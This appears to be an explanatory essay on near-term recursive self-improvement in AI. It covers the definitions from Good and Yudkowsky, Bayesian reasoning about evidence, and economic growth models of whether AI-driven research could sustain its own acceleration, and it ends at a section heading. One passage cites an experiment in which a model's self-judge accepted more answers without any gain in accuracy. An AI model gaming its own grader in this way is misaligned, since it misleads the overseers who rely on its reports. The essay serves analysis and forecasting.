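# Near-term recursive self-improvement in AI, and what progress in mathematics and cybersecurity says about it

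## What recursive self-improvement means, and what makes evidence for it weak or strong

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which AI systems improve their successors, and each round of improvement makes the next one easier or faster. The idea is about sixty years old, but for most of that time it was a matter for philosophers and futurists, because no AI system could do a useful part of an AI researcher's job. AI systems can now do some of that work. *When AI builds itself*, a 2026 Anthropic essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, reports that by May of that year the company's Claude models were writing more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase.

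In the same year, AI systems proved famous open conjectures and broke into hardened test networks. Some people reason that machines able to outdo mathematicians and security engineers will soon outdo AI researchers, whose work looks similar. Others answer that a computer can easily check whether a proof or break-in succeeded, but that much of AI research can't be checked this way. The two camps mostly agree about what the systems did, but disagree about what "recursive self-improvement" means and how much evidence success at one kind of task provides about another.

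### From Good to Yudkowsky

The argument goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he reasoned, such a machine "could design even better machines", and an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow.

Good's argument follows almost from the definition up to the point where a machine designs a better one, but the explosion requires two more assumptions. The process must repeat, with each machine designing the next, a step that *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) finds implicit in Good's text. Each gain in intelligence must also lead to a large enough further gain. The philosopher David Chalmers made this second assumption explicit in 2010 as the "proportionality thesis", which holds that more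 intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems (Cunningham, *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, 2026). If improvements get harder to find faster than the machines get better at finding them, progress slows, even with no human involved. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) makes this objection to Good directly.

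The name came later, and Cunningham and his co-authors could not establish who coined it. They credit Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, with popularizing it and perhaps with inventing it in 2001. Yudkowsky imagined a "seed AI", a program built to understand and modify itself. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that by self-improvement he meant growth in the system's capacity to improve, not just better performance at tasks. A chess program that plays itself a million times falls outside his definition, because it gets better at chess but not at making chess programs.

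Yudkowsky expected recursive self-improvement to have abrupt results. According to a summary of his December 2008 post, reprinted in *[SEQ RERUN] Recursive Self-Improvement*, when a process that can improve other processes is turned on itself, we should "either see it flatline, or FOOM" (slang for a sudden, explosive rise). He thought progress at anything like a human pace very unlikely. The likelihood of such a takeoff was a main subject of his long debate with the economist Robin Hanson that winter, which Dai and Crowley describe in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*.

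The automation of AI development in the 2020s was more piecemeal than a program redesigning itself. Anthropic's staff first used chatbots for snippets of code, then agents that edited whole files, and then agents that run code and hand hours of work to other agents. People still choose most of the goals. Whether this counts as an early stage of Yudkowsky's process depends on which of several definitions one uses.

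### Four things under one name

Public arguments about RSI run together at least four claims:

1. A model is more capable. It scores higher than its predecessor or does something new, such as proving a theorem, and nothing follows about how it came to be better.
2. AI helps its developers. Engineers and researchers use it to write code, find bugs and run experiments.
3. AI speeds up AI progress as a whole. The help is large enough, and falls on the right parts of the work, for models to improve faster than they otherwise would.
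4. The loop sustains itself. Better models speed up research so much that progress keeps accelerating without faster growth in chips or staff.

None of these guarantees the next. A model could be excellent at number theory and of little use to the people who train models. Speeding up one part of a job may also do little to speed up the whole. If coding takes half the time of a project and AI makes coding instantaneous, the project goes only twice as fast. Engineers call this limit Amdahl's law, and Anthropic has run into it. Its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and human review of that code became a new bottleneck. The company calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain.

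AI can speed up research without starting a self-sustaining loop. Suppose it doubles the speed of research but then becomes no more useful. Progress would continue at twice the old rate, which would matter a great deal, but it would not keep accelerating.

In academic papers on self-improving systems, a better model is easily confused with a better process for improving it. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) reviews 114 studies, 90 of which described their own systems as RSI. It separates claims about the product (the final system is better) from claims about the process (the system has become better at improving). Nine in ten of the RSI studies tested the product on something beyond the tasks used in development. Twenty-six studies claimed a better improvement procedure, but only four of those tested the earlier and later procedures with the same starting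 system and budget to see which produced the better successor. The other 22 may still have been right about their systems, but without that comparison, a better result could have come from a better starting system rather than a better procedure.

Autonomy is a separate question from all four claims, because it concerns who does the work and doesn't determine how fast progress is. A system could build its successor slowly with no human help. Much of the public confusion about RSI arises because some people use the term for autonomy and others use it for feedback of any strength.

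The programmer Willison (2026) defines RSI broadly, as "when AI systems help train their successors". Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) accordingly reported that RSI "may already be underway". John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, similarly said in ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) that people have used models "in supportive roles" for years to create the next ones. All three describe the second item on the list.

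Favaro and Clark use the term narrowly, only for an AI system "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor", and add that "we are not there yet". Richard Socher, whose company Recursive Superintelligence has the stated aim of RSI, said in TechCrunch's *RSI is the new AGI* (2026) that all the work of thinking up, carrying out and validating research ideas "would be automatic". METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, notes an intermediate usage by the researcher Nathan Lambert, who speaks of RSI only when the feedback makes growth faster than exponential. Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing* (2026) uses the term for models that keep learning after release, which is a different subject.

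The same speaker sometimes uses RSI in two senses. OpenAI wrote of "early signs" of RSI in its current systems, as quoted in *RSI Is the New AGI*, from DeepLearning.AI's newsletter. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) distinguished "progress toward RSI" from "full RSI", which the company does not yet know how to reach safely. Within weeks of the essay with Favaro, Clark was separating a "maximalist" RSI, the autonomous successor, from a "prosaic" one, a compounding speed-up of the laboratories' productivity. The looser sense makes for more striking headlines. When OpenAI announced in February 2026 that its model GPT-5.3-Codex had been "instrumental in creating itself", Futurism's *Creation Myth* judged this "Not quite" the long-awaited sign, because the team had used early versions of the model to debug the training run and manage deployment.

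So Thickstun can say that RSI has been happening for years, and Anthropic can say that it has not arrived, without necessarily disagreeing about the facts. For technical purposes, Cunningham and his co-authors replace the term with "self-sustaining acceleration", which means that AI is enough to accelerate progress even if human labor, computing power and other outside inputs do not grow. This is the fourth claim, and the one that would prove Good right.

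### What is the "self"?

Eryk Salvaggio argues in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) that nobody has said what the "self" is. An actual improvement loop has several parts, including a model that proposes changes and a test for deciding which to keep, whereas the phrase suggests a single thing that improves itself. Salvaggio quotes a survey of 1,250 papers, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026): "every improvement loop is a claim that some signal can substitute for human judgment". On his reading, a loop improves one automated part, at one task, for as long as its signal is reliable. He adds that AI agents are many copies of the same trained model, so without outside input they would converge on the same ideas, like a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker until the sound turns to noise.

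This argument works against careless uses of the term, but it is weaker as an argument that no loop can form. Good's idea concerns feedback in the development of technology, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that such feedback can run through agents, people, automated tests and computers together, with no program rewriting itself. Salvaggio's question still needs an answer, because what counts as evidence depends on what the "self" includes. If it is a whole company, a year of fast progress may be due to new chips and new staff. If it is the model alone, nothing today qualifies. At OpenAI, for example, people still set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue. Defining the loop as acceleration without faster growth in chips or staff avoids this difficulty, because it allows for a large system but rules out those outside causes.

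The microphone comparison also supports the idea of a runaway loop, because a loudspeaker howls when each pass through the circuit is stronger than the last. Salvaggio must therefore mean that what grows is worthless, and there is some evidence for this. In one experiment that Chen, Zhu and Zheng cite, a model's own judge accepted more and more of its answers, but the answers became no more accurate on a hidden test. Chen, Wang and Qu find that self-improvement is strongest where a formal checker supplies the signal and weakest where a model grades itself. A researcher named Yang told Der Spiegel (2026) that "the real gap on the way to autonomous systems is verification".

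This is why the kind of task matters so much to the dispute. A task is checkable if a computer can easily test whether an attempt succeeded, as with a formal proof or a working exploit. In an open-ended task, choosing the goal and judging the result are part of the work. Developers train models on checkable tasks by letting them try many times and reinforcing the attempts that pass, a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Salvaggio credits this method with much of the recent progress in mathematics and coding, but argues that such gains need not extend to the other abilities that a self-improvement loop would need.

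### Dates and measures

"Near-term" means the next few years, and most of the current argument is about 2027 to 2030. *What does "recursive self-improvement" mean for the technology?* reports that Clark sees a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system will be able to create its successor with no human involvement. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Salvaggio quotes, expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030. These dates are for different events, and none is for a self-sustaining loop.

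Three measures of AI ability recur in these forecasts. The first is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. In SWE-bench, for example, a model gets a real software project and a real bug report, and it passes if its fix passes the project's own tests. Models' scores on SWE-bench rose from low single digits to nearly full marks in two years. People call a benchmark saturated when scores get this high, and it can no longer be used to distinguish good models from better ones.

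METR's time horizon takes longer to reach a ceiling. It is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate, usually 50%. A model with a 12-hour time horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person 12 hours, though the model itself may finish much sooner. Anthropic cites time horizons of about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 two years later. This measure is now nearing its ceiling too. METR estimated a time horizon of "at least" 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, close to the limit its tasks could measure.

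The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), so that models tested on different benchmarks can be compared. Anthropic has an internal version, the AECI. Cunningham and colleagues use the index in their estimates but warn that both the ECI and the time horizon have flaws.

All three describe the model, the first item on the list of four. Tracked over time, they can also show that progress has sped up, but not why. A company that doubled its computing power might see the same speedup as one whose AI had begun to do research.

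### Weak evidence and strong evidence

Probability theory measures how weak or strong evidence is by its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing the evidence if a hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the hypothesis is false. To update a belief, we convert its probability to odds, multiply by the ratio, and convert the result back to a probability.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that a self-sustaining loop will begin by 2030. Those are odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. An observation with a likelihood ratio of 1.2 raises the odds to 0.3, which is a probability of 0.3 divided by 1.3, or about 23%. An observation with a ratio of 6 raises the odds to 1.5, which is a probability of 60%. The numbers here and in the table are illustrative and are not estimates about AI.

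| Chance of the observation if the loop is coming | Chance if it is not | Likelihood ratio | Belief afterwards, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 75% | 1.2 | 23% |
| 6% | 5% | 1.2 | 23% |
| 60% | 10% | 6 | 60% |
| 30% | 60% | 0.5 | 11% |

Weak evidence still supports the hypothesis slightly. Only a ratio below 1, as in the last row, counts against it. Showing that some feat is weak evidence for a loop therefore doesn't show that the loop is far away, because it doesn't undermine whatever grounds the person had for the original 20%.

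The event in the second row has a 5% chance under one hypothesis and a 6% chance under the other. It would be surprising, but it is no stronger as evidence than the routine event in the row above, because the strength of evidence depends on how much more likely the event is under one hypothesis than under the other. A machine's proof of a famous theorem may therefore favor neither hypothesis by much. The ratio also depends on which claim is being tested. A new proof is nearly conclusive evidence that a model is more capable, but it may be weak evidence about whether progress will sustain itself.

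The strength of the evidence then depends largely on what one expects in a world without a self-improvement loop. If developers in that world train models hard on everything a computer can check, they will also get proofs and exploits, and the likelihood ratio stays near 1. If proving a deep theorem takes the same skill in choosing problems and dropping dead ends that AI research takes, such proofs would be rarer in that world and the ratio would be higher. The disagreement is about how abilities transfer from one task to another, and evidence can help resolve it.

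Small likelihood ratios can also have a large combined effect. Ten independent observations at 1.2 each multiply to about 6.2, which would raise the same person's probability from 20% to 61%. But ten theorems from models that share a training method are far from independent. After the first one or two, the rest are expected under both hypotheses, so each new proof adds less evidence than the one before.

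Good reasoned this way himself. He was a Bayesian, a statistician who treats probability as a degree of belief to revise as data come in. According to Gizmodo, he gave even the existence of God a small positive probability so that he could learn from new data if any arose. If he had started at zero, no evidence could have changed his belief, because zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio, however large, is still zero.

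## Economic models of when improvement sustains itself

Good's argument holds only if each gain in machine intelligence leads to a large enough further gain. Economists can quantify "large enough" using a model of research that builds on its own results. Charles Jones published the standard version in 1995, and most of the recent work on self-improving AI adapts it.

### The growth equation

Let S stand for the quality of AI software, meaning everything that makes AI better apart from more chips: algorithms, training data, fine-tuning and the tools around a model. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, treat an improvement as a doubling of S if it helps AI research as much as running twice as many copies of the AI on the same chips. Let R stand for research input, which for now is just the amount of thinking that goes into research.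 The model is:

growth rate of S = a · R^λ · S^(−β)

The constant a only sets the units. The exponent λ (lambda) allows for duplicated effort, since two hundred people working at once do not discover twice as much as one hundred. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 1.5 times as fast. The exponent β (beta) measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, each doubling of S cuts the growth rate from a given research effort by 29%.

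With only human researchers, progress stays steady as long as the workforce grows fast enough to make up for ideas getting harder to find. If the workforce stops growing, progress slows. If AI makes every researcher twice as productive and then gets no more useful, progress speeds up at first. But the researchers also use up the easier ideas sooner, so the growth rate gradually returns to where it was. The faster growth lasts only if β is zero, meaning ideas never get harder to find.

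If AI does the research, R grows in proportion to S, and the growth rate becomes proportional to S^(λ−β). The growth rate then rises with S only if λ is larger than β, that is, if the ratio r = λ/β is more than 1. This ratio is the number of times software quality doubles each time cumulative research input doubles. When r is above 1, each doubling of software quality takes less time than the one before.

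With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, r is 1.2. If S initially doubles in three months, which is Davidson and Houlden's figure for the recent pace, each later doubling takes 93% as long as the one before. After about 22 months, S has doubled ten times, a thousandfold gain, and the doubling time has fallen to six weeks. Under the equation, S becomes infinite after 45 months. No real technology does that, so Davidson and Houlden add a ceiling and let r fall steadily as software approaches it.

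### When the chips do not grow

AI researchers need chips as well as ideas, because they test ideas by training models. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and other work that did not directly contribute to a released model. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) counts the need for such experiments among the strongest objections to the idea that AI could keep improving itself through software alone.

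To include it, split research input into labour L, whether human or artificial, and experiment compute C:

R = L^α · C^(1−α)

The weight α (alpha) is the percentage by which research input rises when labour rises by 1%. If AI supplies the labour and the stock of chips is fixed, the growth rate of S becomes proportional to S^(αλ−β), and progress accelerates only if αλ/β is more than 1. With r at 1.2 and α at 0.5, αλ/β is 0.6. Each doubling then takes 15% longer than the one before, and the thousandfold gain that took 22 months takes five years. In this version, software keeps improving without limit, but ever more slowly.

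So the weight of labour can determine the result. Cunningham and colleagues show that when a company spends efficiently, an input's weight equals its share of spending. They also cite an estimate that about a third of the cost of training frontier models went on researchers' salaries. A weight of one third would reduce the product to 0.4.

Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, so chips are not fixed in practice. The fixed-chips condition tests whether AI's own contribution is enough to keep progress accelerating. A loop that fails this test could still add to the progress driven by growing compute.

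The formula for R also makes the strong assumption that labour can always make up for missing compute at the same rate. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input replaces another, and the formula sets it to 1. The table shows what happens at other values. In each row, AI multiplies research labour by 900 while compute stays fixed, labour and compute start with equal weight, and λ/β is 1.2.

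| Elasticity of substitution | Research input rises by a factor of | Weight of labour afterwards | Loop strength (above 1 accelerates) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (poor substitutes) | 2.0 | 0.1% | 0.001 |
| 1 (the formula above) | 30 | 50% | 0.6 |
| 2 (good substitutes) | 240 | 97% | 1.16 |

If labour and compute substitute poorly for each other, 900 times as much labour only doubles research input, and adding more labour after that contributes almost nothing. The loop then fades whatever the value of r. If they substitute well, compute soon stops mattering, and whether improvement sustains itself depends again on whether r is greater than 1.

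Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. In their baseline model, the two were strong substitutes. In a second version, where progress depends on the number of experiments near the size of the largest current models, compute may well be a binding limit. The versions rest on different assumptions about whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. Data from four companies over ten years are too limited to show which is right.

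*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) lists four ways around a compute shortage: better extrapolation from small experiments, software gains that reduce the compute each experiment needs, a shift to methods that rely less on compute, and improvements that need no experiments. Each would raise the true elasticity. None has been tried in the relevant case, with a research staff hundreds of times larger than today's.

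### Estimates of r

Published values of r do not all measure the same thing. Davidson and Houlden define r as αλ/β, so their central estimate of 1.2 already accounts for fixed compute, and multiplying it by α again would count the bottleneck twice. With their α of 0.5, an r of 1.2 corresponds to a λ/β of 2.4. The worked case above, which ended at 0.6, applies only if λ/β itself is 1.2.

They reach their 1.2 in six steps. The starting point is an analysis by Epoch AI of image-recognition models, in which training efficiency doubled 1.4 times for each doubling of the number of researchers. The other steps are adjustments:

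| Adjustment | Estimate of r after it |
|---|---|
| Starting point: image-recognition models | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also yields more capable models | 2.8 |
| Methods applied after the main training run add further gains | 4 |
| Experiment compute no longer grows | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get new, larger hardware to design for | 1.7 |
| Returns worsen as software matures | 1.2 |

Only the starting point and the hardware adjustment rest on measured rates of algorithmic progress. The rest is mostly judgement, and an error at any step carries through to the final estimate. For example, Davidson and Houlden cut the estimate by a quarter to account for experiment compute. They argue that growing compute had not raised the number of frontier-sized experiments, because frontier models grew as well. But if compute and staff had grown at the same rate in the past, an α of 0.5 would call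 for halving the estimate. The remaining steps would then bring the median estimate to about 0.8, and the loop would fade.

Davidson and Houlden acknowledge this by giving a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They spread the probability evenly on a logarithmic scale, which puts about 58% of it above 1. Their "~60%" chance that progress at first accelerates comes from this calculation. It is a careful guess, and small changes to the steps would change it a good deal.

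Cunningham and colleagues estimate r more simply. In a period of steady progress, r equals the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research input. They take both rates to be roughly threefold a year, which gives an r of 1. Their research input includes experiment compute, so this is an estimate of λ/β, before any allowance for the bottleneck. The same paper lists estimates of algorithmic progress as high as tenfold a year, which would make r about 2.1.

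All these numbers come from years when compute was growing fast, and *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* warns that some gains credited to better algorithms may have depended on the extra compute. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, helps a lot in large training runs but only a little in small ones. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates by Gundlach and co-workers that algorithms for the main training run improved 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. In the extreme case, better algorithms add nothing until the bigger computers they were designed for are built, and an r estimated from past data is too high for a world where compute stays fixed.

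A reasonable answer is that researchers may have designed algorithms for large scale because they kept getting larger computers. University laboratories already look for algorithms that make better use of limited computing power. Other researchers, or an AI, would have strong reason to do the same if their supply were fixed, but nobody knows how much improvement they would find.

### A large jump without a loop

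Davidson and Houlden's main result depends less on r than one might expect. They assume a system that replaces each human researcher with 30 equally able AI copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. They estimate about a 60% chance that software alone would then produce more than three years of total AI progress in one year, and about a 20% chance that it would produce more than ten.

Much of that comes from the jump at the start. By their formula, 30 copies speed up software progress only 2.8 times, because they duplicate one another's work, while thinking 30 times as fast speeds it up 5.5 times, for a combined factor of 15. After also considering other methods, including interviews with AI researchers, they estimate a median speedup of 8 times, with a range of 2 to 32. They also assume that software accounts for half of AI progress, so a year at eight times the old software pace equals four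 years of ordinary progress, even without further acceleration. If r is 0.8, so that the loop fades, the same jump would still produce about 2.4 years of ordinary progress in the first year.

A burst like that would be a very large event for anyone living through it, but it wouldn't be a self-sustaining loop, and seeing it happen would not show that r is above 1. The model produces the burst by assuming full automation with no human checks slowing things down. It does not predict when, or whether, an AI able to replace every researcher will exist.

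### When AI does only part of the work

AI currently does some of the work and people do the rest. Suppose AI takes over 80% of the work and does it ten times faster. A 100-hour project then needs 20 hours of human work and 8 hours of machine work, 28 in total, so it finishes about 3.6 times faster. Even infinitely fast AI would make the project only five times faster, because the 20 human hours remain. Raising AI's share to 95%, at the original tenfold speed, makes the project 6.9 times faster. Past a certain point, automating another task saves more time than speeding up the tasks already automated.

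*Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Benjamin Jones, 2025) generalizes this into a model. (Benjamin Jones is not the Charles Jones of the growth equation.) The gain depends on the share of tasks AI performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. The calculation above assumes the strongest kind of bottleneck, in which every project needs the same human hours whatever the machines do. The gain can be larger if faster coding lets a team run twenty rough experiments instead of one that took a week of careful thought to choose.

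The company's overall speedup is smaller still. If labour and compute have equal weight, a 3.6-fold gain in labour speeds up software research by a factor of the square root of 3.6, or about 1.9. If software accounts for half of AI progress and chips for the other half, overall progress is only about 1.4 times as fast.

In November 2026, METR had just found that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled over a year, probably in large part because of AI. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, published that month, METR researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) ran this calculation backwards, working from the doubling to how much faster the company's researchers must be working to produce it.

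Overall progress, measured as effective compute, is the product of training compute and algorithmic gains, so their growth rates add up. If training compute keeps growing at its old pace, any extra growth must come from algorithms. To double the overall growth rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast as before if they used to supply half of it, or 2.5 times as fast if they supplied two thirds. Cotra therefore gives a range of about 2.5 to 3, which she widens to 2 to 3 because both the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

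Cotra next gives labour and experiment compute equal weight. Speeding up algorithmic progress by some factor then takes the square of that factor in labour, so going two to three times faster takes four to nine times as much labour. But faster progress also uses up the easy ideas faster, and the human workforce grows no faster than before. AI therefore has to help more and more to hold the new pace. Cotra estimates that the necessary uplift after several months would be about tenfold, with wide uncertainty either way. Staff at Anthropic had informally reported an uplift of about twelvefold.

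She means that each researcher would work ten times as fast, as if living through ten days for every day outside. On Davidson and Houlden's parameters, a tenfold increase in speed makes software progress 3.2 times faster, while a tenfold increase in headcount only doubles it.

Cotra's result depends heavily on weighting labour and compute equally. If labour had a weight of two thirds, a threefold gain in algorithms would need about 5 times the labour instead of 9. With a weight of one third, it would need 27 times. The result agrees with the staff's own estimate, which is some reassurance, though people are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up. The loop sustains itself only if the uplift keeps rising fast enough as the models improve, and a tenfold uplift alone does not show that it will.

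### How much research does one more point of ability buy?

Cunningham and colleagues built their model around that last question. The basic equation assumes that AI labour grows in step with software quality, but they break that relationship into three steps: better algorithms make models more capable, more capable models add to research effort, and research effort produces better algorithms. For each step, they ask how much a 1% change in one thing changes the next, which economists call an elasticity. If the product of the three elasticities is more than 1, the acceleration sustains itself.

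The calibration measures ability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, where one point is the gap between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8. The past relationship between compute and the index implies that a threefold gain in algorithmic efficiency adds about 7 points. With r at 1, keeping up the pace after such a gain takes about three times the research effort. So the loop sustains itself if those 7 points triple research effort, which works out to about 15% more effort per point.

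The actual gain per point appears to have been lower. Opus 4.8 is 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its first coding agent. Measured uplift at that time was not clearly above zero, and in the spring of 2026 Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold uplift. Spread over 16 points, that is about 9% per point, compounded, which gives a loop strength of about 0.6, below the 1 needed for improvement to sustain itself. The economists think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. It also describes only human labour, which is one of several inputs to research. If labour has half the weight, the gain per point is nearer 4%.

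Two things could overturn the conclusion. First, if algorithmic progress is tenfold a year rather than threefold, the threshold falls from 15% to about 7%, which is below the 9% estimate. Second, the 9% is an average over more than a year in which the effect was probably growing. If uplift at Anthropic rose from fourfold to twelvefold between the spring and the autumn, the gain per point was above the threshold provided the company's models rose by less than about 7 points in that time (or less than 4, if labour has half the weight). The uplift figures are self-reports from two different surveys, so they are a reason to measure again but don't establish that the gain passed the threshold.

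The same paper offers another way to estimate the effect, using research budgets. If a company spends efficiently, the extra research effort per point should equal the share of its research budget spent on running AI, multiplied by a factor for how much a more capable model is worth compared with more copies of the old one. Older studies put that factor between 0.15 and 0.3, so reaching 15% per point would require spending between half and all of the research budget on running AI. Nobody outside the companies knows the true share, but it is rising fast. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

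In a METR note on the paper, Whitfill and Cunningham call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Their caution seems right. On these numbers, the loop was not yet strong enough to sustain itself by mid-2026, but it was within a factor of two of that threshold, and the inputs are at least that uncertain.

The paper also describes accelerations that stop. If training a model takes two processes and AI can speed up only one of them, the other eventually takes up nearly all of the time, and speeding up the first any further hardly helps. Some parts also have little room to improve. For example, code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can at most double in speed. In both cases, progress accelerates for a while and then stalls, unless AI learns to improve the slow part as well.

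An acceleration could also be lopsided because the abilities that help improve algorithms may be narrow, mostly in tasks that a computer can check. Those abilities could improve quickly while broader ones lag. Cunningham and colleagues think this kind of acceleration is more likely in the near term. They expect it would bring solutions to long-standing problems in mathematics while progress in messier fields stayed slow.

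The analysis so far leaves out the economic feedback loop, in which more capable models earn more revenue, which buys more chips, which make models more capable. Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek worked out the general condition for accelerating growth in a 2026 paper, and Cunningham and colleagues adopt it. The condition uses a table of how strongly each stock (algorithms, chips, data) speeds up the growth of every other. Growth accelerates if the table's dominant eigenvalue is more than 1. In the simplest case, this eigenvalue is the sum of the loops' strengths, so a software loop of 0.6 and an economic loop of 0.5 would be enough together, though each would fade alone.

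This makes acceleration look more likely than the software-only models do, but the acceleration depends on buying chips faster, which in turn requires factories, power stations and permits that take years. Local opposition helped to stop at least 20 data center projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026. This kind of acceleration also falls outside the narrower idea of a loop that needs no faster growth in chips.

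### Agents that pick the low apples

In most of these models, AI either makes human researchers faster or replaces them altogether. Neither quite describes a world where agents make real improvements on their own and companies still hire people. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) models that case. It treats possible improvements as apples on a tree and AI as a robot that picks faster and more cheaply than a person but reaches only the lower branches.

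If h is the share of apples within the robot's reach, then after spending x_A on agents and x_H on people:

apples left = h · e^(−r_H·x_H − r_A·x_A) + (1 − h) · e^(−r_H·x_H)

Here r_A and r_H are the rates at which agents and people, respectively, find apples per unit of money spent on them (both are unrelated to the r in the growth equation). Spending on either reduces the first term, but only spending on people reduces the second.

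Suppose agents can reach 40% of the apples and find them at a tenth of what it costs a person. The company should spend only on agents until they have picked five sixths of the apples they can reach, which is a third of all the apples on the tree. After that, each further dollar is better spent on people. By then the agents have picked about twice as many apples as people would have for the same money. But "two agents are not as good as two humans," as Cunningham and Shetty put it, and doubling the budget for agents at that point would add very little.

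Each new generation of models can find improvements that earlier ones could not, so agents' contributions come in jumps, each followed by a plateau. This also explains why an agent's measured ability depends on where it starts. It finds much more to improve in an algorithm that only people have worked on than in one that other agents have already worked on. Cunningham and Shetty roughly estimate that agents in March 2026 were worth between a week and a month of a professional's work on a well-studied problem.

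Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR test that gives some support for the plateau. Agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. They found cheap gains early, but their progress flattened after a few thousand dollars of spending, whereas money spent on people kept producing gains. METR (2026) cautions that the method measures only agents working alone, and that people working with AI might do considerably better. The flattening could also be specific to this problem, which a community of enthusiasts had already optimized for two years.

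A loop can still sustain itself despite diminishing returns within one generation. Cunningham and Shetty extend the model so that the robot grows taller by eating the apples it picks. If apples are densely packed just above its reach, a little extra height lets it pick enough to keep growing, and it climbs the tree without human help. If they are sparse there, it stops. Whether AI improvement sustains itself therefore depends on how many improvements lie slightly beyond what agents can now do, and nobody can count those before they are found.

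The paper suggests that the density varies from one part of AI development to another. Ways of prompting a model or connecting it to tools are cheap to test, so agents can try thousands. Changes to the main training run are slow and expensive to test at full scale, so it is worth thinking hard before trying one. Spurts of improvement would therefore be more likely to come first in the parts that are cheap to test. The model also leaves out factors that work in the opposite direction. A human discovery can bring new improvements within the agents' reach, and agents help people as well as working alone.

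### What the equations leave open

The models disagree mostly because they make different assumptions about a few quantities, and the data on those quantities are poor. Cunningham and colleagues found almost no evidence on how much research effort a gain in AI ability adds, though their whole result depends on it. They would like to see a randomized trial of how much more researchers get done with a more capable model. It is also unclear how well labour and compute can replace each other. A company could find out by giving teams randomly chosen amounts of each, but that would be expensive. As a cheaper alternative, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both.

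A harder problem is that every estimate of r is based on data from human researchers. Applying it to an AI workforce assumes that a million copies of one model would duplicate each other's work as much as thousands of different people did, and that new ideas would get harder to find at the same rate. The copies might do worse, since they tend to produce similar ideas, or better, since they can share everything they learn.

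Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* adds that the usual models assume enough research input can produce any rate of progress at any time. In practice, an organization has to learn how to run much more research in parallel, and how fast it can learn this is a separate unknown. Epoch AI still expects automated research to cause a technological explosion, but thinks the standard argument is especially weak on when it would happen.

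The equations also have no term for research judgement. Davidson and Houlden assume that AI has it, Cunningham and Shetty include it in the height of the robot, and Cunningham and colleagues list it as future work. If AI agents cannot learn to choose good problems and drop bad ones, human judgement remains part of the 20% of the work that limits the overall gain to fivefold. If they can, that limit goes away and compute becomes the main constraint.

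AI companies hold many of the missing numbers. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending among people, experiments and running AI, and what share of technical advances their models produce. The researchers could find no public figure for spending on running AI in research.

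## Signs that would separate a self-improving loop from ordinary progress

Nobody can yet measure directly whether r is greater than 1, so evidence of a self-sustaining loop must come from its effects. The table lists five of these effects, along with what ordinary progress should produce instead.

| Sign | If there is a loop | If progress is ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| Progress accelerates but spending growth does not | Models improve faster although chips, staff and data spending grow at their old rates | Faster improvement follows faster spending or a new method, then levels off |
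| The gain depends on AI's work | Without AI, research loses most of the extra speed | Without AI, research slows only a little |
| The speed-ups grow | Each model generation adds more to the pace than the last one did | Each generation adds the same amount or less |
| AI's discoveries work at full scale | Gains from small experiments survive in the largest training runs | Many of the gains shrink or disappear in large runs |
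| People direct less of the work | AI chooses more of the directions and judges more of the results, and progress does not suffer | AI carries out more of the work, but people still choose and judge |

### Faster progress without faster spending

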